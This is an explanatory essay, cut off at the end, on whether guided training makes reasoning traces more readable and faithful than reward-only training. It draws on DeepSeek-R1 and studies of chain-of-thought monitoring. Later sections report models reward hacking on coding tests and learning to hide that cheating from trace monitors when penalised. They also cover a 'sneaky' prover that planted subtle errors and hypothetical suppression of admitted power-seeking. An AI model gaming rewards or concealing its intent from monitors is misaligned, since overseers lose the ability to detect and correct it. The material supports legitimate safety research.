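# Are reasoning traces from guided training more interpretable than those from reward-only training?

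## Reasoning traces and the two ways of training them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before answering. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace can run to thousands of words of calculation, false starts and checks. Because most of it is in ordinary language, people tend to read it as an account of how the model reached its answer. Users read it to decide whether to trust the answer, and safety researchers check it for signs of misbehaviour.

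Whether it is right to read the trace that way may depend on how the developer trained the model. Some developers show the model examples of good traces, or reward it for writing clearly. Others reward it only for correct final answers, regardless of how the trace is written.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the process formally. At each step, the model uses the question and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one and appends it to the text. This repeats until the model picks a special end token or reaches its token limit. The same process produces the trace and the answer, usually with only a marker between them.

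Feeding the text back in matters because of the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models. For each token, a Transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. A late layer's results can reach an early layer only through a token the model has written. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the trace, which then serves as working memory. They do not conclude that people can always understand the trace, since a model could in principle use words in a private sense. The argument also does not cover easy questions, for which the model may not need a trace and may write one only because it tends to.

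### Supervised fine-tuning

Both kinds of training start from a base model, which has been pretrained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model outputs George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar.

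Here is a small problem for the next stage. If an adult ticket costs £14 and a child pays half, how much do two adults and three children pay? The answer is £49.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs a worked solution, written by a person or another model. Suppose it reads: "A child pays £7. Three children pay £21. Two adults pay £28. The total is £49." The training program runs the question and this solution through the model. At each position, it looks up the probability the model gave to the next token in the text. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text, and the program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it.

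So every word of the example affects the loss. A model inclined to begin with the adults would do the arithmetic just as well, but its loss would be higher because the example begins with the children. The loss doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so if the worked solution had ended in £94, the model would have learned to write £94. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) trained one model by both methods on the same mathematics problems, using traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as the SFT examples. They point out that the SFT updates depended only on how well the model predicted R1's text.

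### Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only a question and a program that can check the answer, not a worked solution. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, describes the basic cycle. The model writes several complete responses, the program checks each one, and each correct response gets a fixed reward and the rest get nothing.

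*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used a version of this called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares responses to the same question. The model writes sixteen responses, and each one's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of the sixteen responses to the ticket problem end in £49 and earn a reward of 1, while the other twelve earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the four correct responses score about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Every token in a response gets that response's score, and the update makes the tokens in the four correct responses more likely and those in the other twelve less likely.

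The tidy solution above would score +1.7. A response that repeats the question four times, switches to Chinese and then writes £49 would score the same. So would one whose mistakes cancel out, with £20 for the children and £29 for the adults.

If all sixteen responses are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Liu and colleagues make this point about base models that never produce a correct response, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that training fails when the problems are too hard for the starting model. RLVR therefore depends on responses that the model already has some tendency to write. Consistent with this, Rajani and colleagues found in their two runs that reinforcement learning changed the model's token probabilities much less than SFT did. Part of that difference may come from the learning rate, which had to be about fifty times higher for SFT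 to work.

Neither method tests whether the trace accurately describes the model's computation. SFT compares the trace with text from another source, while RLVR scores only the final answer. Any truthful traces would therefore be a by-product of training, and the dispute is largely about which method is more likely to produce them.

### A scale of guidance

In guided training, something besides the final answer shapes the trace. Reward-only training scores the final answer and sometimes the layout, but nothing else. These are two ends of a scale, and no existing model has been trained entirely by the reward-only method.

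Layout is the smaller reason. *DeepSeek-R1* uses a prompt template with instructions to think first, then answer, and to put each part inside its own tags. It adds a format reward for using the tags. Rajani and colleagues did much the same, weighting format at 0.2 and accuracy at 1.0. Such rewards set where the trace begins and ends but not what it contains.

Pretraining matters far more. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that its base model's training data included a large volume of reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages in it contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. Liu and colleagues gave that base model 500 mathematics questions before any reinforcement learning, and its responses already included "Aha", "wait" and other signs of self-correction. For the fully open Olmo 3 models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, deliberately added thinking traces to midtraining,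 a late stage of building the base model, and then trained one variant by reward directly from that base.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, measured how much such a variant inherits from its base model. Without changing the weights of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, they forced its responses to open with a paragraph break and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reward. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the midtraining data. When the team replaced that word with "chicken" throughout a smaller midtraining run, opening with "Chicken" raised accuracy from 2.4% to 37.2%. Reward training had mostly made the useful opening more likely; given the same preceding text, the base model and the reward-trained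 model made largely the same predictions about what came next. The experiments used mid-sized models on mathematics and coding problems, and longer training may change more. Still, the readable English in a "reward-only" trace depends a good deal on examples from the model's earlier training.

With that in mind, the common recipes fall roughly into order.

**Reinforcement learning from a base model** is the least guided. *SimpleRL-Zoo* calls it "zero RL training", and its best-known product is DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

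**Reinforcement learning from an instruction-tuned model** starts with a model that has been through SFT on questions and answers, and often through tuning on human preferences, so it already explains its answers in a particular way. *Tulu 3* applies RLVR to such a model. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) does the same with models that follow instructions well but have not been trained to write a separate trace before the answer. A comparison can count such a run as reward-only training, although the starting model has already had plenty of general guidance.

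**A cold start followed by reinforcement learning** begins with a round of SFT on example traces. DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, was first trained on thousands of them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) finds the same order in the published recipe for Alibaba's Qwen3 and notes that R1's developers repeated the cycle, using the model's own best outputs for the second round of SFT. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning as current best practice. The most capable open models therefore mostly combine the two, so a clean comparison between guided and reward-only training usually requires models built for the purpose.

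**Distillation from another model's traces** guides every token and doesn't require reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, the student model copies finished traces, as in the SFT half of Rajani and colleagues' experiment. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses a newer form, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own text and training moves its probabilities at each token towards those of a teacher model. The final model learned from more than ten specialist teachers. This guidance need not come from humans. If the teacher learned its habits from rewards alone, the student copies those habits, whether or not they are readable.

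Developers can also guide the trace during reinforcement learning through process supervision, which bases the reward on the reasoning as well as the answer. Korbak and colleagues give the examples of rewarding traces for being short, taking valid steps, keeping to a style or leaving out offensive content. These rewards target quite different aspects of the trace, from the logic of its steps to its surface wording.

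### Readable, plausible and faithful

A trace is readable, or legible, if a person or another model can easily follow it as text. A readable trace may still misdescribe how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for explanations of language systems in general, before reasoning models existed. They call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

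They also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because raters who don't know how the model works can only judge whether an explanation sounds right, and raters who did know would not need the explanation. Since any explanation simplifies, they expect that none will be perfectly faithful, and they call for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

The faithfulness of a reasoning trace can usefully be split into reliance and disclosure. **Reliance** is how much changing the trace changes the answer. **Disclosure** is whether the trace mentions the factors that influenced the answer.

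In a variant of the ticket example, someone has added a stray note to the question: "the answer key gives £52." The model answers £52 because of the note, but its trace reads: "Two adults pay £28 and three children pay £21. With a £3 booking fee, the total is £52." The trace is readable, but it fails on reliance because the model would have answered £52 whatever it had written, and on disclosure because it omits the note.

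Now suppose there is no note and the trace reads "kid 7 x3 21, 大人 28 → 49 ok". Many readers would struggle to follow it. But the model is using what it wrote, since it would answer £59 if someone changed the 21 to 31 and let it carry on.

A model can also rely on its trace without disclosing everything that influenced its reasoning. For example, it might actually use the trace to add up £28, £21 and £3, but never mention that it included a booking fee because of the note.

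Two further terms concern the outside reader. **Sufficiency** is whether that reader can reach the answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues stress that sufficiency and reliance do not imply each other. A trace may set out steps that anyone could check but that had no influence on the answer, or the answer may depend heavily on a trace too vague to check, such as "find the child fare, multiply, add the adults". **Monitorability** is how well a reader can use the trace to detect a particular property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating on a test. A trace can leave out a great deal and still make that property detectable.

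Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they measure it through proxies, which rest on different assumptions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies can lead to different conclusions on different tasks and models.

Guided training can improve readability directly, because an example trace or a reward for clear language acts on the text itself. It has no equally direct way to improve reliance or disclosure unless the developer rewards those properties too. The question is whether models with more guidance write more readable traces than models trained by reward alone, whether their answers depend more on those traces, and whether the traces mention more of what influenced the answers. A gain in readability would not by itself be evidence of greater reliance or disclosure.

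## The case that guidance makes traces interpretable

The case for guided training starts from the fact that a reward for correct answers does not depend on how the trace is written. In the ticket problem, a tidy solution and a garbled one earn the same reward if both end in £49. Reinforcement learning will favour a private shorthand if it makes the right answer slightly more likely, and wording that makes no difference to the answer can drift. On this view, a trace stays complete and in plain language only if the developer rewards or demonstrates those qualities.

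A reward-only model starts with readable habits from pretraining, but little in its training preserves them. GRPO penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers set the weight on that penalty to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps, the model could move a long way from the base model's style without being far from its own recent versions.

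Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, point out that people need to understand a task to demonstrate or select good reasoning steps, so feedback on steps favors steps that people can follow. Readability matters even to someone who cares only about faithfulness, because people learn nothing from a trace they can't follow, even if the model relies on it.

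### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known evidence is a pair of models that the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI released in January 2025. For one of them, R1-Zero, the team applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. The team skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. The questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, in Chinese or English. The rewards for accuracy and format carried equal weight. The team avoided learned reward models because it had found them too easy to exploit in long runs. It also limited the prompt to layout instructions so that it could observe how the model's reasoning developed without further direction.

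This training raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew longer, and the count of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold.

DeepSeek-AI reports that R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and occasionally mixed English and Chinese, which it tentatively blames on a base model trained mostly on those two languages. The first version of its report was blunter, describing R1-Zero's content as "often not suitable for reading", as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). DeepSeek-AI gave no rate for either problem, so these are the developers' impressions. But when ARC Prize ran R1-Zero on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, it found "little to no evidence of incoherence", though it acknowledged that other users had confirmed the complaint online.

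### DeepSeek-R1

With R1, the developers tried to keep R1-Zero's reasoning ability and fix its text. The training had four stages.

The first was the cold start. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version, explains that the team made the examples largely from R1-Zero's own traces. The team sampled several responses to each of several thousand questions, kept those with correct answers, and used simple rules to remove repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote traces in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more traces, using the human versions as examples, and people checked the results. To deal with any remaining language mixing, the team instructed DeepSeek-V3, another of its models, to translate each trace into the language of the question.

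The team wanted first-person traces that started with understanding the problem, followed by reasoning and checking. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek-AI calls the motive "primarily product-driven", since users find this style more intuitive and engaging. It also warns that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, because the vivid reasoning mostly reflects choices by DeepSeek's engineers. R1-Zero had given only a bare answer after its trace, so DeepSeek-V3 also wrote a short worked solution to follow each trace, and was instructed to stay faithful to the trace and add no new steps.

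The second stage repeated R1-Zero's reinforcement learning and added a language-consistency reward, which is the fraction of words in the trace that belong to the target language. If English is the target and 180 of a trace's 200 words are English, the reward is 0.9. The team added this to the other rewards. Ignoring the format reward, a correct response with that trace would earn 1.9, and a wrong response with a trace entirely in English would earn 1.

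GRPO compares responses within a group, so the language reward can still have a strong effect. Suppose all sixteen responses to an easy question are correct, but eight have a language reward of 1 and eight have 0.8. The average total reward is 1.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the first eight score +1 and the rest −1. Under R1-Zero's rewards, all sixteen would have scored zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

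For the third stage, the team sampled new traces from the second-stage model and kept those with correct answers. The output was still "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", so the team dropped traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. That left about 600,000 reasoning examples. The team added about 200,000 examples of other tasks and used the combined set for a second round of SFT. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that this round started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base. The cold start therefore influenced the final model only through the examples that the second-stage model had written.

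The last stage was more reinforcement learning on a wider mix of prompts. It used learned models of human preference alongside the rule-based and language rewards. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning, while the safety model scored both the trace and the summary.

DeepSeek-AI tested the model after each stage. The table gives percentage scores on AIME, CNMO (a Chinese school mathematics olympiad), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

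| Stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| R1 after the cold start | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| After the second SFT | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The cold start lowered scores by 19 points on AIME and 30 on CNMO, a loss in reasoning that DeepSeek-AI attributes to the small number of examples. Later training recovered the AIME score, but the final R1 still scored below R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA Diamond, though well above it on programming. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, the first version of the report listed better performance, along with readability, as a reason for the cold start. Based on these scores, any performance benefit was uneven.

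The team measured the effect of the language reward separately, on a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. Language consistency gradually fell during reinforcement learning without the reward but held steady with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, while coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. This result is the best support in the R1 work for the argument about indifferent rewards. The model had already learned from cold-start examples that the team had cleaned of mixed languages, yet training on answers made its language less consistent unless the developers also rewarded consistency.

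Language consistency is also the only feature of the text for which DeepSeek-AI gives a measured effect. The claim that R1 is easier to read than R1-Zero is based on the team's own observation. R1 can still mix languages when a question is in neither Chinese nor English. Some of its traces were also illegible in an earlier experiment, which *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* re-runs.

### Two earlier experiments

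Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had earlier compared the two kinds of training more directly, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They trained one version by SFT on human worked solutions. They started the other from a prompt with five worked examples, then repeatedly had it write 96 solutions to each problem and trained it on those with correct answers. The two versions had almost the same error rate on final answers, 22.3% with SFT and 23.5% with answer-based training.

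The team then asked people to read solutions to 200 problems that each version had answered correctly, and to mark the first major mistake in the steps. They marked a mistake in 11.4% of the SFT version's solutions and 19.8% of the other version's. The raters often disagreed. Both raters found a mistake in 4.8% of the SFT version's solutions and 7.9% of the other's, while at least one rater did in 18.0% and 31.7%. The SFT version had the lower rate on both counts, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

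One faulty solution is to a problem about how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The trace correctly calculates six masks a day, but its next step is "there are 2 days in a day". It then multiplies by two and gets the correct answer, 12.

Uesato and colleagues also reduced step errors without using people's judgments of the steps. They trained a reward model to predict only whether a solution's final answer was right. Its predictions agreed with people's step-by-step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. When they used it to choose among finished solutions, step errors in the answer-trained version fell to 12.4%. When they also used it to choose the solutions to train on, step errors fell to 5.5%. They caution that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where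 wrong steps seldom lead to a right answer.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested readability itself in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on similar problems, rewarding only correct answers. The solutions grew longer as the model began solving each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

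Seventy-five people then judged whether solutions from various models were correct, making 15,983 judgements with 45 seconds for each. Raters were slower on the answer-only model's solutions than on those of the model it started from, and OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. The time limit probably exaggerates the difference, since a long solution is harder to check in 45 seconds however clear it is.

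Kirchner and colleagues instead proposed a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then writes solutions in either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role, as instructed. In both roles it earns reward for solutions that the verifier rates highly, but they must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky one. Both kinds of solution are added to the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that worked once is less likely to work again.

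After several rounds, people could check the helpful solutions as well as they could check the starting model's, and the prover solved many more problems than it had at first. But according to OpenAI, the prover's accuracy rose only half as much as the answer-only model's. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax.

The method also depended on the size of the verifier. It worked when the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training compute. With a verifier a tenth of that size, the prover padded its solutions and answered a question about a father's age with "385 dollars". With a verifier as large as the prover, the answers were accurate but hard to read. Better settings might have fixed both problems, but a reward from an unsuitable verifier can evidently make text worse.

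Kirchner and colleagues suspected that accuracy suffered because one text had to serve both as the model's working and as a proof for the reader. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the two jobs. One model solves the problem, and a second, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that a weaker model can check, with no loss of accuracy. The method has not yet been tested with human readers. Readers would also see the translation instead of the text that the first model worked in, so they could not see any error that the translator smooths over.

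### Clear steps and the model's own steps

Comparing R1 with R1-Zero doesn't show which kind of guidance made the text clearer, or by how much, because DeepSeek-AI changed the examples, the rewards and the range of tasks between the two models, and filtered for readability twice. The language-reward experiment changed only one thing, but it measured only which language the words were in, so a trace that repeated the same English sentence over and over would get the highest score.

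The older experiments are better controlled and give good reason to think that training on answers alone can make traces more error-prone and harder to check, at least on school mathematics and with models several generations old. But neither experiment measured whether the model used the steps it wrote. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution, from an account of how the model reasoned. Uesato and colleagues warn that written steps need not represent the model's reasoning, most of which happens inside the network.

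The face-mask solution shows how a trace can be poorly written but faithful. Its sentence about days is nonsense, but the model may well have used the six masks and the two days to get 12. If so, the trace is a more faithful record of the model's reasoning than a polished solution built around an answer the model had already reached.

R1's cold start gives a more specific reason for caution. Annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote R1-Zero's traces after R1-Zero had found its answers, so the wording in the cold-start examples is not the wording that led to those answers. R1 may still have come to reason through text of this kind, since later reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers that followed it, but we can't tell from the style alone. Marjanović and colleagues also warn that R1's human-like patterns may come largely from curated data and SFT.

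Marjanović and colleagues give an example of a very readable trace. R1 calculates that a robe needing two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white takes three bolts in all. It then checks whether "half that much" refers to the blue fibre, confirms that it does, and returns to much the same question twice more before answering three. The researchers found this kind of repetition across several tasks, and do not accept it as evidence that the model is monitoring its own progress. A reader who took each "wait" for a real doubt would follow every sentence but misunderstand what the model was doing.

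Rewarding text for convincing a checker also risks making mistakes harder to spot. The sneaky prover trained on the same verifier's ratings as the helpful one, and its mistakes became subtler over the rounds. People caught fewer of them, although that finding comes from a small pilot study with design flaws. The game can tell the two roles apart because a program can check each answer against the correct one. Checking whether a trace reports what actually influenced the answer is much harder.

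A supporter of guidance could reply that developers should then reward faithfulness as well. The argument's premise seems to require this, since if a trace keeps only the qualities its training encouraged, there is no reason to expect it to be truthful by default. R1's recipe encouraged a single language, a tidy layout and first-person prose. Its instruction to stay faithful applied to the worked solution that DeepSeek-V3 wrote after each trace. Nothing in the recipe tested whether the answer depended on the trace, which Yu and colleagues later set out to measure.

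## The case for leaving the trace unshaped

The opposing argument is that a trace is good evidence about a model only while training doesn't reward the model for how the trace looks. In the ticket problem, a stray note gives the price as £52. If the checking program also has £52 on file by mistake, a model trained by reward alone can write "the note says £52, so I'll go with that" without penalty, because the program checks only the answer. If the developer then starts to penalise that sentence, the model can keep the full reward by dropping the sentence and still using the note, whereas it would lose the reward for accuracy if it ignored the note and answered £49. The trace would look better, but the developer would have lost a sign that something was wrong.

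Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that reinforcement learning treats the trace much as it treats activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. Training scores neither directly and changes both only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. A trace can therefore contain things that the developer has trained the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. The group puts less trust in step-by-step reasoning from an ordinary chat model, because that reasoning is part of the output, and training has pushed all of the output towards looking helpful and harmless.

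The argument depends on traces staying readable without a reward for readability. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, give a reason to expect this. Models learn from human text before any reinforcement learning, so the reasoning that best helps them reach an answer will probably be in human language, and rewards for good answers will then reinforce it. Korbak and colleagues are less confident. They list a drift away from readable English, as developers scale up training on answers, among the threats to monitoring. Supporters of guidance share that concern, but Korbak and colleagues worry that guidance could do damage of its own.

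How much reasoning such pressure could hide depends on the task. On easy questions, a model tends to write its reasoning down even though it doesn't need to, and training could remove that tendency fairly easily. Training would have more trouble removing text that the model needs as working memory, although the model might still leave out the incriminating part of its reasoning.

Models seem to be poor at deliberately shaping their traces. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) reports that this ability is generally low, though higher in larger models, and that it falls with more reinforcement learning and on harder problems. Giving models an incentive to evade a monitor made little difference. But Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its traces than any other current model, and that nobody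 knew this when it came out because the test did not yet exist. The finding about reinforcement learning supports the case for leaving the trace unshaped, since a trace would be weaker evidence if rewards made it easier for the model to control. Still, a model that can't change its trace on request may change it gradually if training rewards the change.

### Penalising what the trace admits

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI first measured how much an unshaped trace helps detect reward hacking, in which a model passes a task without doing the work. While they were training what was then the company's most advanced reasoning model, it found two such hacks for coding tasks, and both spread to nearly every task. The team had GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, look for the cheating. GPT-4o caught 60% of cases when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read the trace,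 with a similar share of false alarms.

Because the monitor works so well, an obvious next step is to make it part of the reward. The team tried this with a less advanced model on coding tasks designed to be easy to cheat on. The prompt included an instruction not to cheat, and a program could check afterwards whether the model had. In the baseline run, the model was rewarded for passing the task's tests. It cheated more and more as training went on, but it did so openly in its trace, and by halfway through, a monitor that read only the trace caught almost every case. In the second run, the model had to pass the tests without setting off the monitor to earn the reward.

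With the penalty, the second model solved more tasks honestly than the baseline model and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. OpenAI's summary, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), puts this more strongly than the paper, saying that the penalty leaves most of the misbehaviour in place and makes models hide their intent.

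Early in training, the penalty clearly helped, producing more honest solutions and no more cheating than in the baseline. About a quarter of the way through, the rate of cheating that the monitor missed began to climb quickly. Baker and colleagues could see this because they had built the tasks so that a program could detect cheating. A developer without such a check would see only that the monitor was raising fewer alarms, which would also happen if the penalty were working.

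The penalised traces remained fluent and mostly sensible. Baker and colleagues describe two ways in which monitoring can fail. The trace may lack the information required for monitoring, or it may contain that information in a form the monitor can't process, like a French trace given to a monitor that works only in English. The complaints about R1-Zero were of the second kind. The penalised run looks like the first, although the team notes that the two are hard to tell apart in practice, since a better monitor might always find something. If the penalised run is a failure of the first kind, a readability test would have missed it.

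Concealment was easy in this experiment. The cheating was simple, and a monitor that also looked at the model's actions would have had more evidence. The team thinks more complicated cheating may be hard to carry out without writing the reasoning down, though it expects this protection to weaken as models improve. It recommends leaving the trace unshaped and accepting a "monitorability tax", meaning somewhat weaker or more expensive models. Kirchner and colleagues' legibility tax is a similar drawback of shaping the trace.

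### Accidents at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Since then, several developers have found that they had unintentionally put pressure on traces. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, adds that the run was small and not part of any production model.

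Google measured open discussion of shortcuts by the frequency of hacking-related words, which fell by 61% over the run. The shortcuts themselves did not become rarer, as features of the solutions that usually go with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had removed the trace from view, so the penalty likely caused the drop in mentions.

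By a rough estimate, much of the 61% came from traces in which the model still mentioned the hack but said less about it. If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned in the trace, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number that the model mentioned at all would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Nearly two-thirds of the hacks were still visible in the trace at the end, a much milder result than the near-total loss in Baker and colleagues' experiment. Google gives the run as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

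OpenAI also had an accident, in which some of the graders, the language models that score responses, had access to the traces during reinforcement learning for several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the responses. OpenAI investigated and found little harm. The only detailed outside assessment is *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that OpenAI showed a draft of its inquiry.

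OpenAI based its reassurance on two findings. Seeing the trace made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' results on a set of monitorability tests stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the same score, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI, and estimates that the inquiry removes about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have raised about these models. The remaining concern is about rare admissions. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in one of every thousand affected responses, and the grader penalized only those mentions. The penalty would affect about 15 responses in every million. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish without any change in its monitorability score, which depends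 on other things. The amount of training is a commercial secret, but Redwood thinks it plausible that ten times that share, or 0.015% of the training, would be more than almost any published experiment on the subject has used. Redwood puts the chance that the accident suppressed admissions of this kind at about 3%.

OpenAI also tested how much grading it takes to change a trace. In several experiments, grading did not change the properties OpenAI studied. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood accepts this result for those properties, such as how confident the trace sounds, but points out that a rare admission might disappear with much less grading.

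Google's and OpenAI's results are compatible. Google penalised shortcuts in its run and then counted how often the model mentioned them. OpenAI's graders could see the traces but apparently mostly ignored them. Letting a grader see the trace is probably much less harmful than lowering the reward when the trace contains an admission.

Anthropic made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale, exposing traces in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes as a mitigating factor that Anthropic was not relying much on traces for its safety claims. A developer may sincerely describe a trace as unshaped and be wrong. OpenAI had put effort into protecting its traces, but it found its own accident only after it built a system to scan past training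 runs for the problem.

### Pressure that arrives through the answer

Hiding the trace from every grader would prevent accidents like these but would not remove all the pressure on the trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that training on outputs alone can make traces look safe while the behaviour continues, and identifies two ways this can happen.

One is generalisation. The same network writes the trace and the answer, so a habit it learns for one can carry over to the other. A model that learns not to mention the stray note in its answers may also stop mentioning it in its traces.

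The other route exists because the model writes the answer after the trace and the answer depends on it, so a trace that mentions the note makes an answer that mentions it more likely. Suppose the developer ignores the trace and gives a reward of 1 to any response whose final answer does not mention the note. Of sixteen responses, eight have traces that mention the note, and six of those also mention it in the answer. The other eight traces omit the note, and only one of them leads to an answer that mentions it. Under GRPO, the nine rewarded responses score about +0.88 each and the other seven about −1.13. The responses whose traces mention the note therefore average −0.63, and those whose traces omit it average +0.63. Those scores apply to the trace as well as the answer, so the update makes the model less likely to mention the note in its trace, even though no grader has read a trace.

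*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* also introduces a remedy for each route and reports that these remedies improved the trade-off between monitorability and task performance compared with regular training. Redwood Research thinks this spillover may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. It says the same of another channel, in which a new model learns from an older model's outputs and inherits any flaws in the older model's traces.

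The comparison between guided and reward-only training depends a good deal on what the reward for the answer measures. A program that checks whether the answer is £49 doesn't score how the answer reads, so R1-Zero's training put little pressure on its traces to be tidy. That pressure arises when a developer also rewards answers for being polite, harmless or pleasing. DeepSeek-AI did this in the last stage of R1's training. It scored only the final summary for helpfulness, which protected the trace from direct pressure but not from spillover from the summary's reward. Baker and colleagues observe that any model has to learn to follow usage policies before the public can use it. A finished product is therefore unlikely to have a wholly unshaped trace, even if its developer never rewarded the trace itself.

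The way developers work can also put weaker pressure on the trace. If raters see the trace, how much they like it can affect how they rate the answer. If a team uses a monitor to find flaws in its training tasks and fixes only those, the remaining hacks are the ones the monitor missed, and training may reinforce them. Baker and colleagues worked this way and had found no sign of the effect, but they thought it deserved study.

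### Different kinds of pressure

Nearly all this evidence concerns rewards that fall when the model reveals something unwelcome. R1's training mostly used other kinds of guidance, namely a reward for keeping to one language and a set of examples to imitate. Whether the argument against shaping the trace extends to these depends on how each one affects the trace.

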